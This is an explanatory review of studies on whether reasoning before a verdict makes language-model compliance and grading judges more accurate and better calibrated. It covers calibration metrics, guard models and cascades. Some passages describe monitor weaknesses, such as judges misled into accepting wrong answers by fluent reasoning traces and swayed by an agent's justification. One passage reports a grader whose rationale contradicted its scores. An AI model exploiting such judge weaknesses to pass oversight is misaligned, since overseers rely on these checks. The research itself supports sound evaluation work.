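# Does reasoning before the verdict make language-model compliance judges better calibrated?

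## What is a calibrated compliance judge, and where does reasoning come in?

A compliance judge is a language model that decides whether a text or an action satisfies a rule written in ordinary language. Online platforms use such judges to screen posts against a content policy, AI developers use them to catch unsafe requests and replies, and researchers use them to grade answers against a rubric, or list of written criteria. A judge returns a verdict and sometimes a confidence level. It is calibrated when its confidence matches how often it is right, so 80% of the verdicts it gives at 80% confidence are correct.

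Many language models can write out reasoning before they answer. This could make a judge's verdicts more accurate without making its confidence more trustworthy. Developers rarely publish the calibration results needed to check. In *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) found no calibration results in the technical reports and model cards of nine recent model releases.

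OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes a basic compliance judge, a model that takes a written policy and a piece of content, writes out its reasoning, and decides where the content falls under the policy. OpenAI trained the in-house tool it is based on by rewarding verdicts that matched human experts' judgments. Most calibration studies allow only two verdicts, but *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (Liao, Nadeem and colleagues, 2026) allows three on whether a scenario violates a rule: yes (coded 1), no (0) and unsure (½).

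### From case to verdict

Suppose an online marketplace bans sellers from claiming in a listing that a product treats or cures a disease. A seller of ginger tea writes, "My mother's arthritis pain went away after a month of drinking this." The seller doesn't explicitly claim that the tea treats arthritis, but many buyers will read it that way.

For a direct verdict, the model reads the rule and the listing, then immediately writes the verdict. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and here it might put 0.70 on "violates" and 0.30 on "complies". For a reasoned verdict, the model first writes a reasoning trace. In it, the model might note that arthritis is a disease, that the sentence reports one person's experience, and that putting it in a sales listing encourages buyers to expect the same result. The verdict's probability now depends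 on the trace as well as on the rule and the listing, and the model might then put 0.99 on "violates".

An ordinary model will reason before its verdict if the prompt tells it to. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) ran the same judges with an instruction to explain before the verdict and with an instruction to give only the verdict, and found the judgments generally less consistent without the explanation. Reasoning models are trained to write a long trace before every answer. To get direct verdicts from these models, Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning's Razor*, placed an empty reasoning block at the start of the output. Their tasks were safety classification and the detection of answers that a source document does not support. Because both conditions use the same model, a difference between them comes from the reasoning rather than from a difference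 in training.

*Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compares reasoning models with ordinary models on question answering. Both were prompted to reason step by step, so the study compares trained reasoning with prompted reasoning and includes no verdicts given without reasoning first. Only one of its pairs, the two modes of Qwen3, uses the same model for both conditions.

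An explanation written after the verdict is something else again. A language model writes from left to right, and each token depends only on what stands before it. For an input $x$, a verdict $v$ and an explanation $e$ that follows it,

$$P(v, e \mid x) = P(v \mid x)\, P(e \mid x, v).$$

The explanation depends on the verdict, but the first factor does not contain $e$, so a later explanation cannot affect the verdict. In the moderation study *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026), the model gave its explanation in a later turn of the conversation, after it had already decided. *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Tian, Han and colleagues, 2026) used an answer form with the verdict first, the confidence score second and the explanation last. An ordinary model filling in that form gives a direct verdict and then justifies it, but a reader who sees only the output could easily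 mistake it for a reasoned verdict.

### Three places to read confidence

The verdict-token probability is the probability that the model assigns to the word stating the verdict, rescaled so that the permitted verdicts sum to one. If $l_V$ and $l_C$ are the model's raw scores for "violates" and "complies", then

$$p(\text{violates}) = \frac{e^{l_V}}{e^{l_V} + e^{l_C}},$$

and the confidence in the verdict is the larger of $p$ and $1-p$. Chegini and colleagues read this figure by appending the opening of the answer form, up to the point where the label is due, and taking the probabilities of the possible next tokens. For a reasoned verdict they did the same at the end of the finished trace. The method needs access to the model's probabilities, which users of commercial models often lack. In a study of rubric grading, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*,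 compared language-model judges that reason and return a verdict with an explanation, but no probability, with "decision models" that return probabilities over the permitted verdicts and no text at all.

Stated confidence is a figure or phrase that the model writes in its answer. Chegini and colleagues asked for a number from 0 to 100, while Yoon and colleagues offered ten bins from "Almost no chance" to "Almost certain". It is available from any model, but its meaning depends on where in the output it comes. Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026), in *CALIBER*, working on mathematics and question answering, distinguish a confidence written before the reasoning from one written after the answer:

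$$p_{\text{question}} = P(c=1 \mid x), \qquad p_{\text{answer}} = P(c=1 \mid x, z, \hat{y}).$$

Here $c=1$ means the answer is correct, $z$ is the trace and $\hat{y}$ is the answer. The confidence written beforehand estimates how often the model would get this case right over many attempts, while the confidence written afterwards estimates the probability that this one attempt succeeded, so the two can differ without either being wrong.

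The agreement rate is the share of repeated runs on the same case that return the same verdict. Tian and colleagues ran each case ten times with some randomness in the sampling, took the majority verdict, and used that verdict's share of the ten runs as the confidence.

For direct verdicts, the agreement rate and the verdict-token probability carry much the same information. A model that puts 0.70 on "violates", and samples its words at their own probabilities, will write "violates" in about 70 of 100 runs. With reasoning in between, the two come apart, because each run has its own trace:

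$$P(\text{violates} \mid x) = \sum_{z} P(z \mid x)\, P(\text{violates} \mid x, z).$$

Suppose a model writes ten reasoning traces about the ginger tea. In seven, it concludes that the listing makes a medical claim, and in three, that an anecdote is not a claim. Each trace ends with a probability of 0.99 on its own verdict. Each run then shows 99% confidence, while the agreement rate is 70%. The uncertainty comes from which trace the model writes. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) gives a similar reason why one token's probability captures only a narrow part of a reasoning model's uncertainty.

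There are signs that reasoning affects each measure differently. On the same safety cases, Chegini and colleagues found that reasoning made verdict-token probabilities less useful for catching violations when false alarms must be rare, but made stated confidence somewhat more useful. The choice of measure also matters for a single judge. Tian and colleagues had models pick the better of two answers, which is a judging task but not a compliance one. GPT-4.1 was right about 63% of the time under all three measures, but the average gap between its confidence and its accuracy was 26 points for stated confidence, 35 for the agreement rate and 34 for the verdict-token probability. For the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, stated confidence had the largest gap, at 12 points, compared with about 7 for each of the others. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) made a small comparison of signals on hard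 science questions and found none reliable enough to use alone in deciding when a model should abstain.

### Measuring calibration and discrimination

Every measure below needs two inputs for each verdict $i$: a confidence $p_i$ between 0 and 1, and a mark $c_i$, which is 1 if the verdict is correct and 0 if it is wrong. Perfect calibration means that

$$\Pr(c = 1 \mid p = q) = q \quad \text{for every confidence level } q.$$

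The expected calibration error (ECE) estimates the departure from this. One sorts the $N$ verdicts into $M$ bins of similar confidence, takes the gap between accuracy and mean confidence in each bin $B_m$, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its size:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|.$$

The result depends on how one draws the bins, a choice that researchers seldom justify, as Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point out. ECE also gives no direction. The overconfidence gap does:

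$$\text{gap} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i} p_i - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i} c_i.$$

The gap is positive for an overconfident judge and negative for an underconfident one. Overconfidence in some bins can cancel underconfidence in others, so a judge with a gap of zero can still have a large ECE.

The Brier score is the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome, and lower is better:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}(p_i - c_i)^2.$$

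Discrimination is the ability to give correct verdicts higher confidence than wrong ones. The usual measure is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct verdict has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half:

$$\text{AUROC} = \Pr(p^{+} > p^{-}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\Pr(p^{+} = p^{-}).$$

An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance. Some studies score the probability of a violation instead, and AUROC is then the chance that a violation scores higher than a compliant case. This measures something different, so AUROC figures from the two kinds of study are not comparable. AUROC also does not describe performance at a particular threshold. For that, safety studies report recall at a fixed false-alarm rate.

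Consider a judge that is right on 80 of 100 cases. If it reports 95% confidence every time, the squared error is $0.05^2$ for each correct verdict and $0.95^2$ for each wrong one. Its Brier score is the average, $0.8 \times 0.0025 + 0.2 \times 0.9025 = 0.1825$. If it reports 80% every time, the score is $0.8 \times 0.04 + 0.2 \times 0.64 = 0.16$. The table also includes a third judge that has the same accuracy but reports 96% on half the cases and 64% on the other half.

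| Judge (right on 80 of 100 cases) | Overconfidence gap | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always reports 95% | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.1825 | 0.5 |
| Always reports 80% | 0 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.5 |
| Reports 96% on 50 cases (48 right) and 64% on 50 cases (32 right) | 0 | 0 | 0.1344 | 0.75 |

A judge that gets 80 of 100 cases right and always reports 80% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is useless for finding the 20 errors. If it always reported 95%, its confidence would be just as useless for finding them and would also overstate its accuracy. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) makes the same point about weather forecasts. A forecaster who gives the long-run frequency of rain every day is calibrated, but a more refined forecast would help people plan each day. Calibration is therefore separate from discrimination, which is how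 well confidence distinguishes right verdicts from wrong ones, and a study that reports only ECE doesn't measure discrimination.

The Brier score reflects both. Take the cases at one confidence level $p_k$, of which a share $q_k$ are correct. Their expected squared error is

$$q_k(1-p_k)^2 + (1-q_k)p_k^2 = (p_k - q_k)^2 + q_k(1-q_k).$$

Summing over levels, with $w_k$ the share of cases at each level and $a$ the overall accuracy, gives the decomposition derived in *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026):

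$$\text{Brier} = R - S + U.$$

The first term, $R = \sum_k w_k(p_k-q_k)^2$, is called reliability, but despite its name it is the penalty for miscalibration. Resolution, $S = \sum_k w_k(q_k-a)^2$, is the credit for separating cases where the judge does well from cases where it does badly. Uncertainty, $U = a(1-a)$, depends only on overall accuracy. For the judge that always reports 95%, reliability is $0.15^2 = 0.0225$, resolution is zero and uncertainty is 0.16, so its score is $0.0225 - 0 + 0.16 = 0.1825$. The judge with two confidence levels has no reliability penalty and a resolution of 0.0256, so its score is $0 - 0.0256 + 0.16 = 0.1344$.

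The uncertainty term matters when comparing direct with reasoned verdicts, because reasoning may change the accuracy $a$. Suppose a judge giving direct verdicts always reports 80% confidence and gets 80 of 100 right. With reasoning, it always reports 95% confidence and gets 83 right. Its Brier score improves from 0.16 to 0.1555, even though it has gone from perfect calibration to 12 points of overconfidence. A better Brier score after reasoning is therefore not evidence of better calibration unless the accuracy and the ECE are reported with it.

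### Why "sharper" is ambiguous

People often call probabilities near 0 and 1 sharp and consider this a strength. Sharpness has two meanings in the statistical literature. *Bayesian Complete-Pooling in Cross-Subject Classification for Motor Imagery Electroencephalogram* (2026), a paper about brain recordings, defines it as a property of the predictions alone, regardless of the outcomes. *Minimum-Risk Recalibration of Classifiers* (2023) defines it as the share of the variation in outcomes that the predictions explain, which is also called resolution.

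If a judge's confidence moves from a constant 80% to a constant 95%, its predictions become sharper, in the sense of sharpness that depends on predictions alone, but its resolution is still zero. If its accuracy stays at 80%, the only effect is to make it overconfident by 15 points. Probabilities nearer 0 and 1 are an improvement only if accuracy rises to match. This is the condition in the forecasters' maxim that one should maximise sharpness subject to calibration, which *The Murphy Decomposition and the Calibration-Resolution Principle* (2020) discusses. It matters for reasoned verdicts because reasoning tends to push verdict-token probabilities towards the extremes.

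### Acting on a verdict or passing the case on

In practice, a judge's confidence can decide who handles a case. Tian and colleagues describe the usual arrangement, in which the system accepts high-confidence verdicts automatically and flags the rest for human review. Suppose that a wrong verdict costs the marketplace 15 times as much as a moderator's review, and that the moderator is always right. If a review costs 1, accepting a verdict with confidence $p$ has an expected cost of $15(1-p)$, so the marketplace should accept the verdict without review only when $p$ exceeds about 0.93.

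If the judge always reports 95%, the marketplace acts on all 100 verdicts, and the 20 errors cost it 300. If the judge always reports 80%, the marketplace sends every case to a moderator and pays 100, which is safe but saves no labour. With the two-level judge, the marketplace acts on the 50 cases at 96%, two of them wrongly, and reviews the other 50. The errors cost 30 and the reviews cost 50, for a total of 80. In this example, calibration prevents the expensive mistake of acting on every verdict, and discrimination saves labour.

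Passing uncertain cases to a second model is cheaper than passing them to a person, but it improves accuracy less than it would if the models' errors were independent. Rao and Callison-Burch sent the uncertain verdicts of a decision model called Jev to low-priced language-model judges. Even with the most favourable thresholds, accuracy rose by at most 2.7 points over the best single judge. The models often made the same mistakes. On Jev's most confident errors, 96% of the language models' verdicts repeated the wrong answer, compared with about 50% if the errors had been independent.

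### What counts as correct

All of these measures require the mark $c_i$, which for compliance nearly always comes from human labels. When the labellers agree closely, it is fair to call a judge wrong where it differs from them. In *PROBE* (2026), a study of whether AI agents follow policies, two of the researchers labelled 208 instances and disagreed on one. The language-model judge reported violations in 77% of the instances, against 20% for the humans, and its verdict matched theirs on 82 of the 207 cases where they agreed.

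Other rules leave room for honest disagreement. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) treats the ambiguity of natural-language rules as a central obstacle to aligning AI systems with them. Liao and colleagues say that no ground truth exists for the rules they studied, OpenAI's published specification for its models' behaviour. The labelling procedure can hide this ambiguity. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) contrasts forced choice, where a rater must pick one verdict, with a format in which the rater marks every reasonable verdict. Under forced choice, a rater who finds both readings of the ginger tea listing reasonable must still pick one, and the label doesn't show that they also found the other reasonable.

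Disagreement among raters can also distort the calibration figures. Suppose seven of ten raters see a violation in each of a set of listings, and a judge reports a 70% chance of violation every time. Measured against the majority label, the judge is always right at 70% confidence, so it appears underconfident by 30 points. *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree* (2022) concludes more generally that even a model that exactly reproduces the distribution of human judgments will look badly miscalibrated against majority labels. *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (2026) keeps ECE but scores each prediction against a label drawn from the distribution of raters' answers. The 70% judge is perfectly calibrated under that scoring.

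The choice of reference could reverse a comparison between direct and reasoned verdicts. If the judge reasons about the same listings and then reports 99%, it is almost perfectly calibrated against the majority label but overconfident by 29 points against a randomly drawn rater. Rao and Callison-Burch use the majority label for yes-or-no criteria, but report cases where all raters agreed separately from cases where raters disagreed, so readers can see how far the result depends on contested labels.

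## Does reasoning make verdicts more accurate?

Reasoned verdicts deserve more confidence than direct ones only if they are right more often. Reasoning usually makes a judge somewhat more accurate. The gain ranges from nothing to more than ten percentage points, and some judges become less accurate.

A small change in accuracy can hide many changed verdicts. Suppose that a judge decides $N$ cases twice, with and without reasoning, and that reasoning corrects $n_{+}$ wrong verdicts and spoils $n_{-}$ right ones. Its accuracy changes by

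$$\Delta = \frac{n_{+} - n_{-}}{N}.$$

If reasoning corrects 12 verdicts in 100 and spoils 10, accuracy rises by only two points, although 22 verdicts have changed.

### The same judge with and without reasoning

The cleanest comparisons switch reasoning on and off in a single model. *Reasoning Is Not Free* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) did this with three small models from Alibaba's Qwen3 family, which can answer with or without reasoning. Each model picked the better of two replies to a prompt, which is not a compliance task. The cases came from three public benchmarks for judges, covering subjects such as mathematics, coding, safety and general knowledge.

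Reasoning helped most in mathematics and coding. It made little difference on safety and knowledge cases, and sometimes lowered accuracy there. Zhang and colleagues looked for the reasons in individual cases. In mathematics and coding, the right verdict often depends on checking intermediate steps, which a judge can do in its reasoning trace. When the better reply is clear from surface cues, as with factual recall and short answers, judges usually reach the same verdict with or without reasoning, so reasoning only adds computation. Reasoning lowered accuracy when the judge widened the question and brought in irrelevant considerations. These patterns come from selected examples, so they are a plausible but untested explanation of the results.

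A compliance judge could make the same mistake with the ginger tea listing. The marketplace bans medical claims whether or not they are true, so the medical evidence on ginger is irrelevant. The judge might still clear the listing if it weighs that evidence and finds it convincing.

Since each mode is sometimes right where the other is wrong, choosing between them case by case can beat using either one throughout. A perfect choice would gain $n_{-}/N$ over always reasoning. Zhang and colleagues trained a router to make this choice. It maximises the expected share of correct verdicts while keeping the expected number of tokens within a budget $C$:

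$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\bigl[\mathbf{1}(\text{verdict correct})\bigr] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[\text{tokens}] \le C,$$

where $\pi$ is the rule that picks a mode for each case. Their full method optimises for the least favourable mix of cases close to the training mix, because a router tuned on one mix can misjudge the benefit of reasoning on another. The possible gain from routing shrank as the models grew, since the larger models' direct verdicts were already more accurate.

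Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, also had an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model choose between two replies. It was right 79.8% of the time without reasoning and 85.0% with it. They then trained a separate version for each mode, and accuracy rose to 90.0% without reasoning and 94.8% with it. Reasoning added about five points both before and after training.

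The labels in this study came from another model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which reasoned at length before each verdict. A judge was therefore counted as right when it agreed with gpt-oss-120b. Liu and colleagues also trained the reasoning judge on that model's traces, but trained the direct judge only on its verdicts. Part of the trained reasoning judge's advantage may come from learning how gpt-oss-120b reasons. A related test, in which judges scored single replies from 0 to 9, supports this. A reasoning judge trained with the traces reached an agreement of 89.3 with gpt-oss-120b, compared with 86.0 for one trained without them. Agreement was measured by Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance and is scaled here so that 100 is perfect.

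On the same scoring task, a more detailed rubric also raised agreement for a judge that gave scores without reasoning. An untrained 14-billion-parameter judge giving direct scores had an agreement of 41.7, which rose to 60.9 when it received a rubric that gpt-oss-120b had written for each prompt. After training, the direct judge reached 87.8 without the rubric and 89.7 with it, the latter about the same as the smaller reasoning judge's 89.3. A platform that wants more accurate verdicts can therefore try writing the rule in more detail, as well as making the judge reason about it.

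### Guard models and unfamiliar policies

Guard models are language models trained to screen requests and replies for harm, so they are closer to compliance judges. In *Safety Through Reasoning*, Sreedhar, Rebedea and Parisien (2025) trained two versions of the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model on the same safety data, one to output the label directly and the other to write a reasoning trace first. The second version learned from example traces by the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, which had been shown the correct labels and explained them.

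They measured performance with F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged cases that are real violations) and recall (the share of real violations flagged) into one score between 0 and 1. On standard safety benchmarks, F1 was 0.832 for the direct version and 0.841 for the reasoning version. The gain is small but probably more than sampling noise, because scores typically varied by less than 0.005 across repeated runs of a trained model. Chegini and colleagues also found that reasoning raised overall accuracy in safety classification.

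The gain was larger when the guard model had to apply a custom policy it had not seen in training. Average F1 rose from 0.845 to 0.878, and nearly all of the rise came from CoSA, one of the two benchmarks, where F1 rose from 0.818 to 0.882. On the other benchmark, which includes bans on financial and tax advice, it rose only from 0.871 to 0.876. CoSA includes settings where the usual safety rules don't hold, such as slurs in a game or graphic descriptions in a film or a legal case, and some of its policies contradict the rules in the training data. One possible explanation is that writing out how the policy applies keeps the model from using the rules it learned in training instead.

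Sreedhar and colleagues also trained a single model to work both with and without reasoning, using reasoning traces for half of its training examples and only labels for the other half.

| Guard model (same base model and training data) | Standard safety F1 | Custom policy F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on labels only | 0.832 | 0.845 |
| Trained on full reasoning traces | 0.841 | 0.878 |
| Trained on one-sentence traces | 0.841 | 0.854 |
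| Trained on both, direct verdict | 0.847 | 0.855 |
| Trained on both, reasoned verdict | 0.846 | 0.868 |

On the standard benchmarks, the model trained to give verdicts both with and without reasoning did equally well either way. Its direct verdicts also beat those of the model trained only on labels, so the benefit in this case came from the reasoning in the training data. A platform might therefore get much of a reasoning judge's accuracy from direct verdicts, as long as its rules resemble those in training.

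Short traces were also enough for familiar rules. On the standard benchmarks, a model trained to write a single sentence of about 15 tokens matched one trained on traces of about 300 tokens. But the longer traces helped with unfamiliar policies. On CoSA, the model trained on them scored 0.882, compared with 0.837 for the single-sentence model.

General training in reasoning was not enough to make a good guard model. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model that DeepSeek had trained to reason scored 0.684 on the standard benchmarks, below the ordinary Llama model's 0.774. On custom policies, the reasoning model scored higher, at 0.836 against 0.788. This comparison is weaker than the others because the two models differ in more than whether they reason.

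### Does more reasoning help?

Three studies vary how much a judge reasons. They use grading tasks, which resemble compliance judgments because the judge applies written criteria in both.

- Grayzel (2026), in *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs*, gave each judge an olympiad problem, a reference solution and a candidate proof. He compared its pass-or-fail verdict with a human grader's.
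- Habibullah, Alshoibi and colleagues (2026), in *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break*, had judges mark the code in a university exam worth 35 marks. Their measure is the average difference between the judge's total and the mean of two human graders' totals.
- Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *OSWorld-Pro*, gave judges the full record of an AI agent operating a computer. For each step, the judge decided which subgoal the agent was working on, whether that subgoal was feasible, and whether the step made progress on it or completed it. The score is the average F1 over these four decisions, from 0 to 100.

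| Task and measure | Judge | Less reasoning | More reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof grading, agreement with humans | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.840 (default) | 0.840 (high) |
| | GPT-OSS-120B | 0.72 (minimal) | 0.84 (highest) |
| Exam grading, average error in marks (lower is better) | Gemini Flash-Lite | 3.34 (off) | 2.05 (on) |
| | Gemini 3 Flash | 1.23 (off) | 1.39 (on) |
| Computer-use judging, average F1 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 74.8 (none) | 82.0 (maximum) |
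| | GPT-5.6 Terra | 77.2 (none) | 80.9 (maximum) |
| | GPT-5.6 Luna | 71.0 (none) | 75.7 (maximum) |

In proof grading, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote about 2,400 reasoning tokens per proof at its default setting and 10,400 at the high setting. The extra reasoning changed ten of its 200 verdicts, correcting five and making five wrong. GPT-OSS-120B improved by 12 points, but it started from a much lower effort and graded a different sample of 200 proofs. At minimal effort, it scored only slightly above the roughly 0.685 that a judge would have scored by failing every proof in that sample. The two results fit a pattern in which early reasoning helps a lot and further reasoning helps little, but the study cannot confirm this because Grayzel did not test Gemini with less reasoning than its default.

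The two exam-grading models also differed in how much room they had to improve. Without reasoning, Flash-Lite gave 1.78 marks too few on average, and with reasoning only 0.15 too few. It also ranked the students better, so reasoning did more than raise its marks. On the second question, the rank correlation between its marks and the human graders' rose from 0.65 to 0.88. Gemini 3 Flash was already accurate without reasoning. On the 100 students used for the comparison, its average error was 1.23 marks, while the two human graders differed by 3.43. Its error was slightly larger with reasoning, but the difference is within the margin of uncertainty.

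In computer-use judging, the average combines a gain on one decision with a loss on another. With reasoning, the F1 of GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of the three models, rose from 67.8 to 94.3 on whether a step had completed a subgoal, but fell from 67.5 to 61.9 on whether a subgoal was feasible. Reasoning made Sol more likely to judge subgoals feasible. It marked 9.7% as infeasible without reasoning and 5.1% with the most reasoning, while human annotators marked 15.3%. Part of the problem may be that feasibility is harder to judge, since human annotators also agreed on it less than on completion. A compliance judge that applies several rules could likewise improve on most of them and get worse on one, so its accuracy needs checking rule by rule.

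A little reasoning can also be worse than none. GPT-5.6 Terra scored 77.2 without reasoning, but 75.6 at low effort, 76.2 at medium and 77.1 at high. Only the two settings above high scored better than no reasoning. Wang and colleagues suggest that too small a reasoning budget may cut the model's reasoning short.

Rao and Callison-Burch ran a larger test of whether extra reasoning makes rubric grading more accurate. Three low-priced judges, GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, each graded about 5,000 cases at their default effort and again at high effort. At high effort, Luna produced 1.8 times as many reasoning tokens, Gemini three times as many and DeepSeek 1.2 times as many. No judge's overall accuracy changed by more than half a point. Across nine sets of cases and three judges, accuracy rose in 12 comparisons and fell in 15. After correction for the number of comparisons,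 the only significant difference was a 2.5-point gain for Gemini on learners' essays.

The extra reasoning changed some verdicts. In a subset of cases, Gemini repeated its original verdict 97.0% of the time when rerun at the default setting, but 94.0% of the time at high effort. Those changes did not make it more accurate overall. All of these judges used some reasoning, so the test shows that more reasoning added little, but not how much the default amount had already contributed.

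Liu and colleagues found a clearer benefit from reasoning in their scoring task. Judges that wrote about 43, 200 and 982 tokens of reasoning scored 79.9, 86.0 and 89.3 respectively for agreement with gpt-oss-120b's verdicts. But Liu and colleagues trained each judge separately, on reasoning traces of the matching length, so the judges differ in training as well as in how much they reason. The reference verdicts also came from the model's high-effort setting, which favours the judge trained to imitate that setting.

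### Explanations that come after the verdict

An explanation written after the verdict cannot change it, but asking for one might, because the request is already in the prompt when the model decides. To separate this effect from that of reasoning, a study would have to ask for the same explanation before the verdict in one condition and after it in another. Liu et al. and Sreedhar et al. compared verdicts given after reasoning with verdicts given without any explanation, so their comparisons do not isolate the effect of order.

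The exam-grading study shows that a judge's explanation can contradict its score. Habibullah and colleagues asked for a score and a rationale, and in some runs told the judge to be harsh and never to give partial credit for code that doesn't run. With that instruction, the open model Qwen2.5-Coder-32B gave 437 of 570 students zero on the first question. For 86 of them, its rationale listed tasks that had earned partial credit. One student received 0 out of 12, although the credits in the rationale added up to 10.

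Reasoning made Flash-Lite less sensitive to the same harsh instruction. Its average error under the instruction was 5.75 marks without reasoning and 3.73 with reasoning. The lower error was still higher than with a neutral prompt and no reasoning, so reasoning recovered only part of the accuracy lost to the instruction's bad wording.

### When the judge sees the answer's own reasoning

A judge can also read reasoning it did not write, such as the trace that led a reasoning model to the text being judged. Showing the judge this trace is a different intervention from having the judge reason, and it can have the opposite effect.

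*How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (Tu, Ni and Bi, 2026) tested ten models on judging whether answers to factual questions were correct, first from the answer alone and then with the answering model's reasoning trace. Qwen3-8B answered 500 questions and got 23.2% right. When another copy of Qwen3-8B judged those answers, it accepted about half of the wrong ones without the trace and 86% with it. The accuracy of its verdicts fell from 58.2% to 33.2%. A trace can be fluent and consistent even when it starts from a false premise, and the weaker judges usually accepted such traces.

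Stronger judges were harder to mislead. With the traces, Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy rose from 75.8% to 84.0%, and the share of wrong answers it accepted fell from 29% to 8%. However, the share of correct answers it rejected rose from 9% to 44%. GPT-4o's accuracy did not change. When the answers and traces came from the stronger model DeepSeek-V3.1, every judge became more likely to accept wrong answers.

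Accuracy alone can hide this problem when most answers are correct. On a set of school mathematics problems where 94.0% of the answers were right, Qwen3-8B's accuracy as a judge rose from 75.2% to 94.6% when it was given the traces. But with the traces it accepted 99% of the answers, and accepting all of them would have given 94.0% accuracy.

Tu and colleagues also altered the traces to test what influenced the judges. Adding true but irrelevant facts made nearly all the judges more likely to reject the answer, and adding false facts increased the effect. The verdicts therefore depended on both how well the trace read and whether its facts were true. A compliance judge could likewise be swayed by how well an AI agent's justification reads when assessing the agent's action.

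### Classifiers that do not reason

Some judges are built to give only direct verdicts. Rao and Callison-Burch tested two of these decision models, TypeSafe's Jev and Perplexity's Decider, against the three low-priced reasoning judges. All five judges applied the same written criteria to cases from seven public benchmarks, grouped into nine panels. Two panels had yes-or-no criteria, for chemistry answers and for a chatbot's replies to health questions. The other seven mostly used graded scales, for essays, dialogues and other replies.

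The yes-or-no panels are closest to compliance judging, and there the decision models held their own.

| Judge | Chemistry answers, accuracy | Health replies, accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Jev | 81.0% | 77.1% |
| Decider | 80.3% | 75.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 77.8% | 70.4% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 76.1% | 79.6% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 79.2% | 76.4% |

Each decision model was compared with the reasoning judges 27 times, once for each judge on each panel. Jev was significantly more accurate in four comparisons and significantly less accurate in another four, all on graded scales. Decider was significantly more accurate in eight and significantly less accurate in five. When judging one criterion at a time, the reasoning judges cost 29 to 325 times as much as Jev.

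These results show that a judge can match small reasoning models without writing any reasoning. They don't isolate the effect of reasoning, because the judges also differ in their training. TypeSafe has not disclosed what it trained Jev on, and Decider's training data included human labels from one of the seven benchmarks.

Jev's probabilities had a calibration error between 0.056 and 0.096 on the yes-or-no panels. Decider's calibration error was 0.084 on the chemistry answers and 0.148 on the health replies, where it was overconfident. Rao and Callison-Burch did not collect probabilities or stated confidence from the reasoning judges, so their study cannot show which kind of judge is better calibrated.

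The reasoning judges repeated Jev's most confident errors in 96% of their verdicts on those cases, although Jev doesn't reason. About 50% would be expected if their errors were independent of Jev's. The sample held Jev's 12 most confident errors on each of the seven graded panels, 84 in all. The expected rate comes from how often each reasoning judge gave the same wrong answer on other cases with the same criterion and the same correct label. For Decider's most confident errors, the reasoning judges repeated 86.5%, against 47.9% expected.

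More reasoning did not help. At high effort, the reasoning judges repeated 97.2% of Jev's confident errors. Some of these may not be clear errors, because the labellers disagreed on 62 of the 72 cases that several people had labelled. The models may all be applying an interpretation of the criterion that some labellers share.

### Sending doubtful cases to a reasoning judge

These shared errors limit what a platform can gain from a cascade, in which a cheap judge passes its doubtful cases to a reasoning judge. On those cases, the cascade and the reasoning judge give the same verdicts. Any difference in accuracy between them comes from the cases the cheap judge keeps:

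$$\text{accuracy}_{\text{cascade}} - \text{accuracy}_{\text{reasoning judge}} = \frac{k_{+} - k_{-}}{N},$$

where $k_{+}$ counts the kept cases that only the cheap judge gets right, and $k_{-}$ those that only the reasoning judge gets right. If the two make the same mistakes, both numbers are small.

In the most successful cascade on the health replies, Jev kept about two thirds of the 406 cases and passed the rest to Gemini at high effort. Among the kept cases, only Jev was right on 15 and only Gemini on four, so the cascade was $(15-4)/406$, or 2.7 points, more accurate than using Gemini throughout. Among the cases passed on, only Gemini was right on 33 and only Jev on 16, so the cascade was $(33-16)/406$, or 4.2 points, more accurate than using Jev throughout.

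The threshold in this example was the one that worked best on these same cases, which tends to overstate the gains. When Rao and Callison-Burch chose the threshold on half of the cases and tested it on the other half, with the reasoning judges at their default effort, cascades starting with Jev did worse than the best single judge on six of the nine panels. On seven panels, however, a cascade roughly matched the best reasoning judge at less than half its cost.

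A reasoning judge can therefore be useful for rechecking doubtful cases, but a cascade doesn't catch confident mistakes. The cheap judge never passes those cases on, and the reasoning judge would probably repeat the mistakes if it did. To find them, the marketplace would have to send a sample of the cheap judge's most confident verdicts to human moderators too.

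## Why does the verdict's probability become extreme after reasoning?

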